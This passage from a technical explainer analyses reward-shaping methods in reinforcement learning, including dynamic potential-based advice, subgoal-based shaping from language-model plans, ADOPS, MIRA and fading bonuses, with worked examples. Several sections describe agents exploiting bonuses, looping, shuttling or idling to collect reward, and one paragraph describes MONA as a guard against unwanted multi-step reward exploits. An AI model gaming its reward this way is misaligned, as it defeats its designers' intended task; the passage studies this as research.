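Harutyunyan and colleagues called the method dynamic potential-based advice. They showed that once Φ has converged, F equals the designer's bonus on average.

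They also claimed that the method preserves the optimal policy. In their derivation, the shaping terms add up to −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential before training. If Φ₀ is zero, there is nothing to add back, and the agent can choose the action with the highest shaped value. In the pole-balancing experiment, agents with the method kept the pole up for an average of 9,982 out of 10,000 steps at the end of training, compared with 9,511 for agents with the raw bonus and 5,115 for agents without advice.

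But the two claims conflict. If F equals the raw bonus on average, an agent that maximises r + F has the same preferences as one that maximises r + R†. A raw bonus can change the optimal policy, so this method can too.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in the derivation. Its sum starts at time zero and leaves −Φ₀, so it is valid only for the first state and action of the whole training run. For a choice at time t, the sum starts at t and leaves −Φₜ(s, a). The agent therefore has to add back the current potential, even if the potential started at zero.

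In the two-route example, suppose the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 for each move along the long route. Once Φ has converged, the two first moves have the following values for an agent that completes whichever route it begins.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| True value | **0.81** | 0.656 |
| Learned potential Φ | 0 | −0.410 |
| Shaped value, with the initial Φ of zero added back | 0.81 | **1.066** |
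| Shaped value, with the current Φ added back | **0.81** | 0.656 |

The shaped value of the long route is 1.066, the same as the agent would get from the raw bonus. Only the current potential restores the true values.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw by testing the method in a two-by-two grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the advice was a bonus of 1 for moves away from it. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the optimal policy. Raising the initial rate of random moves from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 didn't help. Agents that added back the current potential did learn the optimal policy.

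The original experiments tested only advice that was broadly right, so they could not reveal this failure. In the 20 × 20 grid, the raw bonus for moving right or down trapped agents in a loop, while agents that received the same advice through a learned potential Φ reached the goal quickly. A fully converged potential should have produced the same loop, so Φ was probably still far from convergence. It starts at zero, so the shaping term is small at first and gradually approaches the full bonus.

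The corrected method, however, can slow learning. When Behboudian and colleagues changed the advice in the small grid to reward moves towards the goal, agents with the correction learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

The first recommended move shows why. All potentials are still zero, so F is zero and the shaped estimate does not change. But the move lowers Φ(s, a) from 0 to −0.1, because Φ had a learning rate of 0.1 in this test. When the agent adds the potential back, it rates the recommended move at −0.1, below the moves it hasn't tried. Φ then keeps falling and the shaped estimate lags behind, so the agent continues to underrate good advice. Once both have converged, they cancel and the advice has no effect.

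A fixed potential avoids this problem because adding it back gives the agent a preference from the start, which a potential learned from zero can't do. The original method's speed-up therefore came from the same bias that could change the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and lets the advice influence the choice of action for a limited time.

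### When a plan moves to its next subgoal

Plans can break the cancelling in a similar way. In the framework of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model writes a list of subgoals and gives the agent a score between 0 and 1 for its progress on the current one, g. The potential is

Φ(s, g) = c × score

where c sets the scale. The agent's policy takes both s and g into account, so the pair (s, g) can serve as the state. Ordinary potential-based shaping on these pairs would preserve the optimal policy, however wrong the scores were. But the paper defines the shaping term as

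F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the old subgoal in both terms. The algorithm does the same: it computes the shaping term first, and only then checks whether the agent has completed g and should move on.

The terms cancel as long as g stays the same. Suppose that after t earlier moves, the agent moves into s′, completes g and gets the new subgoal g′. This move contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s′, g) to the discounted sum, and the next move contributes −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s′, g′). Because the two potentials refer to different subgoals, they leave a remainder of

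γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping terms sum to −Φ(s₀, g₀) plus one such remainder for each change of subgoal. The published proof omits these remainders.

When the subgoal switches, the score for the old subgoal is close to 1, because the agent has just completed it, and the score for the new one is usually low. The remainder is then close to γᵗ⁺¹c. In effect, the agent receives a bonus for each subgoal it completes, the kind of reward that potential-based shaping is supposed to avoid.

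Take a plan for the two-route example that first asks for y₂, the second cell of the long route, and then for the goal. To keep the numbers simple, let the score be 1 for a completed subgoal and 0 otherwise. The agent reaches y₂ on its second move, so the remainder is 0.9²c = 0.81c. The long route becomes better than the short one when

0.6561 + 0.81c > 0.81

that is, when c exceeds 0.19. At c = 1, the long route has a shaped return of 1.466. The remainder has the same effect as a one-time payment of 0.9c for reaching y₂, and at c = 0.19 that payment is 0.171, the threshold for a raw subgoal bonus.

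The remainder also depends on the score for the next subgoal. If the language model scores progress towards the goal at 0.4 when the agent arrives at y₂, the remainder falls to 0.486c and the threshold rises to 0.32. An error in either score changes the size of the bonus.

Replanning also changes the subgoal. The framework requests a new plan at regular intervals and can also request one when a subgoal takes too long. The agent gains if it scores higher on the abandoned subgoal than on the replacement, and loses if it scores lower. It could therefore gain by almost completing a subgoal and then waiting for a new one. A new plan can also repeat an earlier subgoal, which would let the agent collect the same bonus more than once.

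To repair the method, the designer puts the new subgoal in the first term:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

All the terms then cancel except −Φ(s₀, g₀). Wang and colleagues use this form in D-Shape, where the goal changes on every move. The agent must not choose the subgoals itself. If it does, Φ(s, g) depends on its action, and the agent has to add the potential back, as Srivastava and Jerath's manager would.

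The repaired version can discourage the agent just as it completes a subgoal. Suppose c = 1 and the agent has a score of 0.5 at y₁ for progress towards y₂. When it moves into y₂, the plan switches to the goal, for which its score is 0, so the shaping term is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The optimal policy stays the same, but the agent may take longer to find it. The designer can avoid this drop by including completed subgoals in the potential:

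Φ = c × (subgoals completed + score on the current one) / (number of subgoals)

With two subgoals, the potential is 0.25 at y₁ and 0.5 at y₂, so moving from y₁ to y₂ earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2. As before, the potential must be zero where the episode ends.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their theorem numerically, but the subgoal never changes in their test. The test has three states in a row and four different potentials, and the optimal policy stayed the same with each. One of the results also shows that the final state kept its potential, which should have been 0. With Φ = 1 in the other two states, the shaped value of the first state should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.10. The paper reports 0.71, which is the value if the final state also has Φ = 1. Each of the two moves then gives F = −0.1, for a discounted total of −0.19, and 0.9 − 0.19 = 0.71. The error doesn't affect the optimal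 policy in this test because it rewards the agent for finishing, which was already optimal.

The paper's training experiment, in which an agent had to find a key and open a door, doesn't test the shaping term either. The researchers switched shaping off because the language model was too slow to score every move. The agents also never advanced to a second subgoal, because the program looked for phrases such as "unlock the door" but the model had written steps such as "Turn left to face east again". How much the remainders would matter in practice is therefore unknown.

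Other researchers don't claim that their subgoal rewards preserve the optimal policy. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method for web-navigation agents that has weaker guarantees in exchange for frequent feedback on progress. Wang and colleagues, who study reward functions written by a language model, note that the results on changing potentials require a specific structure and don't cover every bonus that varies over time.

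### Changing a bonus only where it would alter the choice

Researchers have kept looking for a method that accepts any bonus and still preserves the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several candidates on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rewards so rare that agents usually need a bonus to find any. The bonus comes from random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Without modification, this bonus leads agents to take unnecessary risks, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

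Two of the methods give the agent the bonus and subtract it later. The first, potential-based intrinsic motivation, makes the whole deduction at the last move. Discounting has made each unit of reward worth less by then, so the deduction has to be larger than the original bonuses. If the bonuses add up to U when discounted to the start, the deduction at the last of N moves is U/γᴺ⁻¹.

In the two-route example with b = 0.1, the discounted bonuses on the first four moves of the long route add up to 0.344, and the deduction on the last move is 0.344/0.656 = 0.524. In Montezuma's Revenge, an episode can last 4,500 moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the deduction at the end of such an episode is about 10¹⁹ times the discounted bonuses. Forbes and colleagues observed deductions of that size, and the agents almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored.

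The second method, generalized reward matching, can take back each bonus after a fixed number of moves, which keeps the deductions small. The shortest delay, one move, worked best in preliminary runs. In the two-route example, the agent would receive a bonus of 0.1 and lose 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 on the next move. Both methods require that episodes end and that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions.

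Forbes and colleagues' own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), leaves a bonus alone unless it would alter the agent's choice. The program keeps separate estimates for the true task reward, V_E and Q_E, and for the bonuses, V_I. It then calculates

Δ = [V_E(s) + V_I(s)] − [Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s′)]

The first bracket is the average value of the agent's current policy, including bonuses, and the second is the value of action a, also including bonuses. The program adjusts F in two cases:

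- If a is worse than average for the task but the bonus would make it look as good or better, the program lowers F until a is slightly worse again.
- If a is at least as good as average for the task but bonuses elsewhere would make it look worse, the program raises F until a is level with the average.

Suppose the program knows the optimal values in the two-route example. With b = 0.1, the first move of the long route would be worth 1.066 in total, compared with 0.81 for the short route. ADOPS changes the bonus on that move from 0.1 to about −0.156, which brings the total to just under 0.81. With b = 0.02, the long route is worth only 0.738, so ADOPS doesn't change the bonus, even though it is not a difference of potentials.

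ADOPS can also keep some bonuses that the other two methods would cancel. For example, a bonus equal to the true task reward doubles the reward on every move, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With exact values, ADOPS keeps this bonus in full.

In practice, the program has only estimates, which describe the agent's current policy rather than the optimal one. Forbes and colleagues prove that the method still preserves the optimal policy under two further assumptions. The estimates must converge, and training must not settle on a policy if changing a single action would produce one the agent clearly prefers.

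Suppose an agent always takes the long route with b = 0.1, but estimates the value of both routes correctly. ADOPS then raises the bonus for the first move of the short route by 0.256, so both routes are worth 1.066 and the agent has no reason to switch yet. If it takes the short route more often, the long route falls below the new average and ADOPS makes it look worse. The assumption about training ensures that the agent doesn't stop at the tie. But if the agent has never tried the short route and estimates its value at zero, ADOPS makes no adjustment, and the agent learns as it would with a raw bonus.

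Because the estimates improve during training, Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the adjustments in gradually. They ran each of the three versions of ADOPS 20 times. All three scored higher on average than the raw bonus, but the paper reports a statistically significant difference only for the gradual version (p = 0.038). Because this comparison covers three versions and only one game, it is modest evidence that the method improves on the raw bonus.

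The evidence against reward matching is somewhat stronger. Both of its versions scored significantly lower than the raw bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031), with ten runs each. Policy invariant explicit shaping also scored lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). In this game, the raw bonus scored higher than three methods designed to preserve the optimal policy, although it doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved.

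## Adding the bonus to the advantage instead of the reward

A designer can leave the reward as it is and add the bonus to the advantage, the estimate that determines how strongly the program reinforces each action. Nourzad and Joe-Wong do this in MIRA, published in February 2026. MIRA builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and limits how far the policy can move in one update. A second network, the critic, learns the value of each state from the true task reward, and the program uses these values to estimate the advantages. MIRA then adds a utility bonus to the estimates. This bonus is a score for resemblance to stored trajectories.

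### From a suggestion to a utility score

Before training, Nourzad and Joe-Wong needed only four prompts to a language model for a task in which the agent walks to a red ball, and about seven for DoorKey, the task with a key and a door. The model answered with subgoals and short trajectory segments, which they stored in a memory that links the goal to its subgoals and each subgoal to its segments. Each segment has a confidence and an estimated reward, which measures the segment's progress towards its subgoal.

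When the agent produces a segment with a higher estimated reward than the best one stored for the same subgoal, the new segment replaces the old one in memory. When the agent successfully carries out a suggested segment, the confidence assigned to that segment rises. The program deletes segments that have contributed nothing for 100 episodes, unless they lead to the final goal.

When the program queries the language model again during training, the model gets only the agent's limited view of the grid. It can answer with a short plan, which the program adds to the memory, or name an action to discourage. The program then directly lowers that action's score, making the agent somewhat less likely to choose it.

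A filter removes doubtful answers. If the model's word-by-word probabilities are available, the program takes their geometric mean and accepts the answer when the mean is at least 0.65. Otherwise it asks for three answers and accepts an answer if at least two agree. Both tests measure how consistent the model is, so a mistake the model makes confidently every time will pass.

For each step the agent takes, the program finds the matching step in a stored segment and calculates

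U = confidence × estimated reward × goal overlap × similarity

The similarity is 1 if the agent's position, direction and action all match the stored step. It is 0.7 if only the direction differs, 0.4 for a weaker match in which the agent faces a quarter-turn away from the stored direction, and 0 otherwise. To compute the goal overlap, the program reduces each subgoal to an object and an action type, then divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items. "Go to the door" and "toggle the door" share the door but not the action, so their overlap is 1/3.

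Suppose a stored segment has a confidence of 0.8 and an estimated reward of 0.5. The agent is pursuing the same subgoal and takes the stored action in the stored position, but faces a different way. The utility of this step is

0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.28

### The shaped advantage

PPO then uses a shaped advantage in place of the ordinary one:

Ã = ηA + ξU

The weight η rises to 1 during training, while ξ falls towards 0. Nourzad and Joe-Wong keep ξ smaller than η throughout. For DoorKey, they list ξ as 0.25 followed by 0.15. For the other tasks, ξ lies between 0.2 and 0.9.

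With ξ = 0.25, the step above gets an extra 0.07. If η is 1 and the critic estimates the action's advantage at −0.05, slightly below average, the shaped advantage is +0.02. PPO therefore makes the action more likely, although ordinary training would make it less likely.

### What the extra term maximises

A shorter paper on the same method, *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026), argues that PPO keeps its convergence guarantees because the utility doesn't change the reward. But PPO uses the advantages to update the policy, so changing them can change what training maximises.

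Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, proved this for several algorithms that train language models on problems with checkable answers. In GRPO, one of these algorithms, the model answers each problem several times, and the program divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If ρ is the probability of a correct answer, ordinary training maximises ρ, while GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √ρ. Both increase with ρ, so the best policy for any single problem stays the same, but the trade-off between problems changes. A small gain on a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50 per cent, although the reward for a correct answer is the same.

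MIRA's utility contains outside information about which action to take, so it can do more than change trade-offs. The policy gradient theorem, as stated in *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018), shows what the extra term does.

1. Write d(s) for how often the agent visits state s under its current policy. To raise the expected return, training follows the gradient Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a), where the sums run over states and actions.
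2. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) therefore changes nothing, and the advantage A(s, a) can replace Q(s, a).
3. When the program adds ξU to the advantage, the gradient gains the term ξ Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) U(s, a).
4. This term is the gradient of ξ Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) U(s, a) with d held fixed. It raises the expected utility of the agent's next action, averaged over the states that the agent currently visits.

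If the designer added U to the reward, step 3 would contain the sum of the present utility and all discounted future utilities in place of U(s, a). The agent would then have a reason to move to states where it can collect more utility. It has no such reason in MIRA, where training favours the action with the highest ηQ + ξU in each state and Q contains only the true task reward. The current bonus still biases the choice of action as long as ξ is positive, but future bonuses do not affect it.

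The derivation treats U as a fixed function of the state and the action. MIRA's pseudocode, however, aligns the end of the agent's trajectory with the end of the stored segment, so whether an early step matches can depend on how many steps the agent takes afterwards. This gives later actions some influence on earlier utilities, but the utilities still don't add up over time as rewards do.

### The two-route example

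Nourzad and Joe-Wong don't calculate when their bonus changes the agent's choice. The calculations below apply the formula to the two-route example and assume exact advantages. The suggested route is again the long one, and every move that matches it has the same utility U.

At the start, the short route is worth 0.81 and the long route 0.6561. The long route's first move becomes the better choice when

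0.6561η + ξU > 0.81η

that is, when ξU/η exceeds 0.154. A reward bonus changes the route at 0.0376 per matching move. The ratio between the two thresholds is 4.1, the discounted number of bonuses on the long route. The agent counts all five when they are part of the reward, but only the first when they are part of the advantage.

The loop disappears because no value of ξ makes stepping back from y₄ better than entering the goal. Entering the goal matches the suggestion and has a true value of 1, while stepping back earns no utility and has a true value of at most 0.81. A large enough reward bonus would also make an agent at x₁ or x₂ turn back to take the long route. With the bonus in the advantage it doesn't, because neither of its two possible moves there matches the suggestion and its choice depends only on the true task reward.

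The margin at the start depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the value Nourzad and Joe-Wong use in all their tasks, the short route leads by only 0.0195. With η at 1, a step with a utility of 0.28 adds 0.07 when ξ is 0.25 and 0.042 when ξ is 0.15, so either setting would send the agent the long way. (Many PPO programs also rescale the advantages in each batch, which would change these figures.)

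A loop can return if the memory gives a bonus for stepping back. Suppose a faulty segment gives a net bonus ξU/η of 0.28 for stepping back from y₄ and none for entering the goal, with γ still at 0.9. Stepping back at first reduces the agent's expected return by 0.19, less than the bonus, so the agent starts to do it more often. As it does, the value of y₃ falls and each step back reduces the return by more. This loss equals the bonus when the agent steps back about 40 per cent of the time, which lowers the true value of y₄ from 1 to 0.89. With a reward bonus of 0.28 for the same step, the agent would shuttle between y₃ and y₄ forever, and the true value of y₄ would be 0.

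Small losses can still add up. Suppose a task never ends, and on every move the agent chooses between an action with a true reward of 0.05 and one that earns nothing but has a net bonus of 0.06. The agent chooses the second action every time and loses 0.05 per move, for a discounted total of 0.5 at γ = 0.9. In such tasks, the total loss is at most the largest net bonus divided by 1 − γ, which is the same general limit as for a bonus added to the reward.

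### When a flawed bonus helps

Whether a bonus helps also depends on how good the agent already is. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, compared one small update with a bonus to the same update without it. For a simplified kind of update, they proved that the difference in true return is, to a first approximation, proportional to

E[f(s, a) A(s, a)]

where f is the bonus and the average runs over the states and actions of the current policy. The bonus therefore helps if it tends to favour actions with a positive true advantage.

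A suggestion can pass this test even if it is wrong about an important choice. In the two-route example, an agent that chooses at random has a true return of 0.372. If a bonus raises the probability of every suggested move from 50 to 60 per cent, the return rises to 0.399. The agent starts down the wrong route more often, but it wanders less once there.

An agent that has learned the right move everywhere except at the start, where it still chooses at random, has a return of 0.733. When the same bonus raises the probability of the long route to 60 per cent, the return falls to 0.718. The agent no longer needs the good part of the suggestion, which is a reason to lower ξ during training.

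*Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on training language models in mathematics, uses a safeguard that MIRA lacks: it caps the bonus at |A|/κ. With κ above 1, the bonus can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one. In the two-route example, the long route has an advantage of −0.077 when the agent takes both routes equally often. With κ = 2, the bonus can raise this to −0.038 at most, so the agent still learns to avoid the long route. But when the true reward is sparse and the advantages are close to zero, the largest permitted bonus is also close to zero. The cap therefore removes most of the help in the situation for which Nourzad and Joe-Wong designed MIRA.

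### Evidence on where to put the bonus

The clearest experimental evidence that this placement prevents delay comes from a different kind of bonus. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, rewards the agent for the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) compares the standard version, which uses entropy both as a reward and in the policy update, with one that uses it only in the policy update.

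In one task, an agent walks along a row of five states, loses 0.05 per step and can end the episode only by reaching the far end. An entropy reward of about 0.14 per step turns this loss into a gain of 0.09, so the agent earns the most by never finishing. When the weight on entropy was fixed, agents trained with the standard version, which includes the entropy reward, hardly learned to reach the end, while agents trained without that reward learned to reach it well. In a walking task, a simulated two-legged robot trained with the entropy reward did the splits on the ground and stayed there until time ran out. Entropy doesn't indicate where to go, so these experiments support the prediction about loops and delay but not the one about detours.

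*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that makes an agent deliberately short-sighted, to prevent it from learning multi-step ways of collecting reward that its designers didn't want. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of the step, so it has no reason to prepare for later rewards. It can still exploit a mistake in the approval of a single step, which the paper treats as the easier problem to fix. MIRA makes the agent short-sighted only about the bonus, and the agent still plans ahead for the true task reward. The two-route example shows the same tradeoff, since the agent can still make a wrong first move but no longer shuttles to collect more bonuses.

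Ignoring future bonuses also has a drawback, because a later bonus can contain useful information about an earlier choice. Pham and colleagues showed this by rewarding actions that are common in the agent's own best episodes. In their ten-step task, the first action decides whether the agent succeeds and leaves a recognisable pattern in the later actions. The table gives the success rates after 20 updates.

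| Use of the bonus | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.858 |
| Only on the first move | 0.102 |
| In the reward on every move | 0.983 |
| In the reward, with 75% of the ranking of episodes corrupted | 0.053 |

The bonus worked well when bonuses on later moves could influence the first choice. It did much worse than no bonus when it was applied only to the first move, probably because an action's overall frequency is a poor indicator of whether it is a good first move. MIRA compares each move with a stored move in a similar position, so its local bonus should be less misleading. The last row shows the risk of letting later bonuses influence earlier choices, since wrong information spreads in the same way.

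On ten Atari games, Pham and colleagues used the same action frequencies either as a reward or in a separate imitation step after the advantage calculation. The reward version scored higher on nine games with each of the two random seeds they compared. The imitation step also used the critic to decide which actions to copy, so placing it after the advantage calculation may not explain the whole difference.

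### What MIRA's theorems guarantee

Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove that utility can keep training going when the ordinary advantages are almost zero. If their average size is at most ε, then

size of the shaped update ≥ ξ × (size of the utility's update) − O(ε)

where O(ε) stands for an error at most proportional to ε. The theorem concerns only the size of the update. A suggestion to take the wrong route can produce as large an update as a suggestion to take the right one.

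One of the paper's assumptions also weakens the result, because it defines a version of the utility multiplied by the average size of the advantage. If that average is 0.001, a utility of 0.28 becomes 0.00028. The utility's update is then about as small as the error term, so the theorem no longer guarantees an update of useful size.

A second theorem states that PPO's limit on each update still holds with the shaped advantage. The limit prevents sudden jumps in the policy, but many small updates in the same direction can still move it far.

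The third theorem covers the end of training, when the shaped update approaches the ordinary PPO update as η approaches 1 and ξ approaches 0. Any stationary point of ordinary training, meaning a policy at which the expected update is zero, is therefore also a stationary point of MIRA in the limit. Nourzad and Joe-Wong conclude that the agent will eventually unlearn errors in the language model's suggestions.

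The theorem shows only that the two methods have the same stationary points. It doesn't show that they reach the same one, or that the one they reach is good. In the two-route example, a policy that always takes the long route is a stationary point of ordinary training. The agent has no experience of the short route, and every move it makes has an advantage of zero because the policy never makes any other move in that state. If the bonus has led the agent to this policy by the time ξ reaches zero, ordinary training won't change it.

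### MIRA's experiments

Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested MIRA on six grid worlds. On FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, agents learned faster with MIRA than with ordinary PPO, but the PPO agents eventually caught up. The other five tasks gave the agent an image of a small part of the grid, and ordinary PPO did much worse there. The training curves average only four random seeds.

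Nourzad and Joe-Wong started all MIRA agents in DoorKey with the same memory and varied the number of queries to the language model during training.

| Method | Queries during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | none | 0.009 ± 0.001 |
| MIRA, initial suggestions only | 0 | 0.295 ± 0.123 |
| MIRA | 10 | 0.902 ± 0.012 |
| MIRA | 20 | 0.91 ± 0.013 |

The agents with only the initial suggestions are the best test of the advantage bonus, and they did much better than ordinary PPO. Most of the improvement came with the later queries, however. Those queries add segments to the memory, but they can also lower an action's probability without changing the advantage, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.295 to 0.902 came from the bonus. Nourzad and Joe-Wong also didn't test a version that adds the same utility to the reward, so we can't tell from the experiments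 whether adding it to the advantage instead made a difference.

A separate test varied the weights η and ξ. Without the utility, the weight on the ordinary advantage made no visible difference to returns until iteration 131. With it, the difference appeared between iterations 81 and 113, which suggests that the bonus helped the critic become useful sooner. The strictness of the filter mattered less, and final returns were similar whether at least two, at least three or all four of the four answers had to agree. With the two-answer minimum, more suggestions entered the memory early on, but overall improvement was slower. With the stricter settings, learning started slowly and then sped up.

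Nourzad and Joe-Wong also compared MIRA with LLM4Teach, the method from *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), in which a language model acts as the agent's teacher. According to *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), LLM4Teach adds a penalty to the PPO objective for deviating from the teacher's choices. This also changes what the agent learns without changing its reward.

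On new DoorKey layouts, agents with LLM4Teach had an average return of 0.912 and a success rate of 97.0 per cent, compared with 0.898 and 95.3 per cent for MIRA. Nourzad and Joe-Wong found no statistically significant difference between the two methods on any of four tasks, but the test was too small to show that the methods perform equally well. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in DoorKey returns runs from −0.181 to 0.209, and the published test statistics match three runs per method.

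MIRA's benefit is clearer in the number of queries. On a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, it needed about 30 per run, while LLM4Teach needed more than 500 and ended with a similar return. LLM-RS, the potential-based method of Bhambri and colleagues, used more than 50. Agents with LLM-RS learned faster at first than those with MIRA but levelled off lower, and Nourzad and Joe-Wong's project page puts MIRA's final performance at more than 1.3 times that of LLM-RS. The comparison with LLM-RS is hard to interpret because the MIRA paper describes that method in one place as potential-based shaping from plans and in another as reward code written by a language model.

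In the first of two experiments on bad suggestions, Nourzad and Joe-Wong replaced GPT-o4-mini with Gemini Pro late in training and switched the filter off. The new model gave worse advice in at least one situation. Given a description of an agent that had explored thoroughly and could see no key, it recommended making "toggle" less likely, although the agent probably already had the key and needed that action to open the door. Learning slowed and the final return fell slightly. The agents already had a well-developed memory and policy by then, so the experiment shows only that MIRA tolerates bad advice late in training. It doesn't test whether MIRA can recover from bad advice at the beginning.

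In the second experiment, each language model supplied the suggestions from the start. Gemma 3 27B's suggestions included checking the door after every pickup, and agents trained with them wasted steps and performed poorly. With Claude Sonnet 4, agents improved early, stalled and later recovered. GPT-o4-mini led to the highest final return, even though its suggestions contained detours. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would rank.

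The door-checking resembles the detour in the two-route example. At γ = 0.99, two unnecessary moves reduce the return that follows by about 2 per cent. If each check takes two moves and the return is close to 1, a net bonus of 0.02 is enough to make checking worthwhile. A utility of 0.28 with ξ at 0.15 provides 0.042. Nourzad and Joe-Wong didn't test whether the agents would stop checking the door once ξ reached zero.

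## Fading the suggestion out

MIRA shrinks the weight on its utility bonus during training, and a designer can do the same with a bonus that is part of the reward. (Some developers of tool-using language models do something similar when they start with dense rewards and end with sparse ones.) The agent then receives

r′ = r + wF

where a decay schedule lowers the weight w to zero. Pham and colleagues, for example, lower it in a straight line over a fixed number of training epochs. They point out that once w is zero, every policy's shaped return equals its true return. The final objective is therefore the true task reward, however bad the suggestion was.

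Before that point, the best policy can change several times. Suppose the two-route example has a raw bonus of 0.3 per matching move, and w falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes. The effective bonus is 0.3w, so the thresholds for a constant bonus apply to it:

| Episodes (approximate) | Effective bonus | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 108 | above 0.268 | Walk to y₄, then shuttle |
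| 109 to 875 | 0.0376 to 0.268 | Long route |
| 876 to 1,000 | below 0.0376 | Short route |

The detour is the optimal policy for about three quarters of the schedule. The short route becomes optimal once w drops below 0.125, but a designer who doesn't know that threshold has to reduce w to zero.

The agent can also keep learning from old bonuses after the schedule ends because, as Bahrpeyma warns, a replay buffer stores the rewards the agent received at the time. If the buffer holds a million moves, the agent may still be learning from bonuses almost a million moves after w reaches zero. As with changing potentials, the program can avoid this by recomputing the shaped reward with the current weight.

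### Policy invariant explicit shaping

After finding the flaw in dynamic potential-based advice, Behboudian and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the advice out of the reward altogether. The agent learns two sets of values and combines them only when it chooses an action:

1. After each move, it updates Q(s, a) with Sarsa, using only the true task reward.
2. From the same move, it updates a second value, H(s, a), which estimates the discounted sum of advice bonuses that will follow. (The paper stores the negative of H and subtracts it, which has the same effect.)
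3. It usually takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + wH(s, a), and sometimes a random one.
4. At the end of each episode, w falls by 1/C. It starts at 1, so the advice has no influence after C episodes.

The discounted sums of rewards and bonuses add, so Q + H is the value an agent would learn if the advice were a raw bonus in its reward. At full weight, an agent using policy invariant explicit shaping therefore has the same preferences as one trained with the raw bonus, including any preference for loops. When the weight falls, the agent trained with the raw bonus still has old bonuses mixed into its estimates and needs new experience to remove them. Policy invariant explicit shaping keeps the bonuses out of Q, so lowering the weight takes effect at the agent's next choice.

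Suppose the advice in the two-route example is a bonus of 0.1 per move along the long route, and the agent completes whichever route it begins. With accurate estimates, H is 0.410 for the first move of the long route and zero for that of the short one. The agent prefers the long route while

0.656 + 0.410w > 0.81

that is, while w is above 0.376. This covers the first 32 episodes if C is 50, and the first four if C is 5.

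### Good and bad advice need different schedules

Behboudian and colleagues first tested the method in their two-by-two grid. Agents learned the optimal policy even when the advice was to move away from the goal. With good advice, they learned only slightly faster than agents without advice, because ordinary Sarsa needs very few episodes in such a small grid.

The tests on larger tasks used only good advice. One task was the 20 × 20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, which had trapped agents in a loop when it was a permanent part of the reward. The other was balancing a pole on a cart. In both, agents learned faster with fading advice than with ordinary Sarsa or the corrected version of dynamic potential-based advice. The best values of C were 100 for the grid and 200 for the pole.

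In the small grid, the researchers tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 for C and chose the best one separately for each kind of advice, which was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. These are the ends of the range, so the bad advice might have worked better with an even faster decay, and the good advice with an even slower one. The tuning therefore relied on knowing how good the advice was, and a designer who knows that the advice is bad can discard it. A designer who doesn't know would need to see how a single value of C performs with both kinds, which the published results don't show.

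Removing a useful bonus did lasting damage in a harder task, the game Montezuma's Revenge. Forbes and colleagues adapted this method for a comparison on the game by applying the weight directly to the exploration bonus and lowering it after every training iteration. The weight reached zero after 15,000 iterations, halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. From the halfway point, the agents trained on the true task reward alone, as the guarantee requires. But reward is so rare in this game that they apparently still needed the bonus.

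Forbes and colleagues attribute the good start to the shrinking weight, which reduced a bonus that was probably too large. A version of their own method with half the bonus also learned faster, which supports this explanation. Their method fades in a correction to the bonus instead of fading out the bonus, and its agents kept their high scores to the end.

### Habits that outlast the bonus

A bonus affects which actions the agent tries, and so what it learns about. Suppose a greedy learner in the two-route example keeps an estimate of each route's return, with both estimates starting at zero. Each time it completes a route, it moves that route's estimate a tenth of the way towards the return it received. It tries each route once, then always takes the one with the higher estimate.

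Without a bonus, the first two tries give estimates of 0.081 for the short route and 0.066 for the long one, so the learner settles on the short route. With a bonus of 0.1 per matching move, the long route returns 1.066 on the first try, so its estimate is 0.107 and the learner takes the long route next. In this example, the bonus then fades to zero over 100 episodes.

| Episodes after the first two tries | Weight w | Estimate for short route | Estimate for long route |
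|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.107 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.893 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.693 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.656 |

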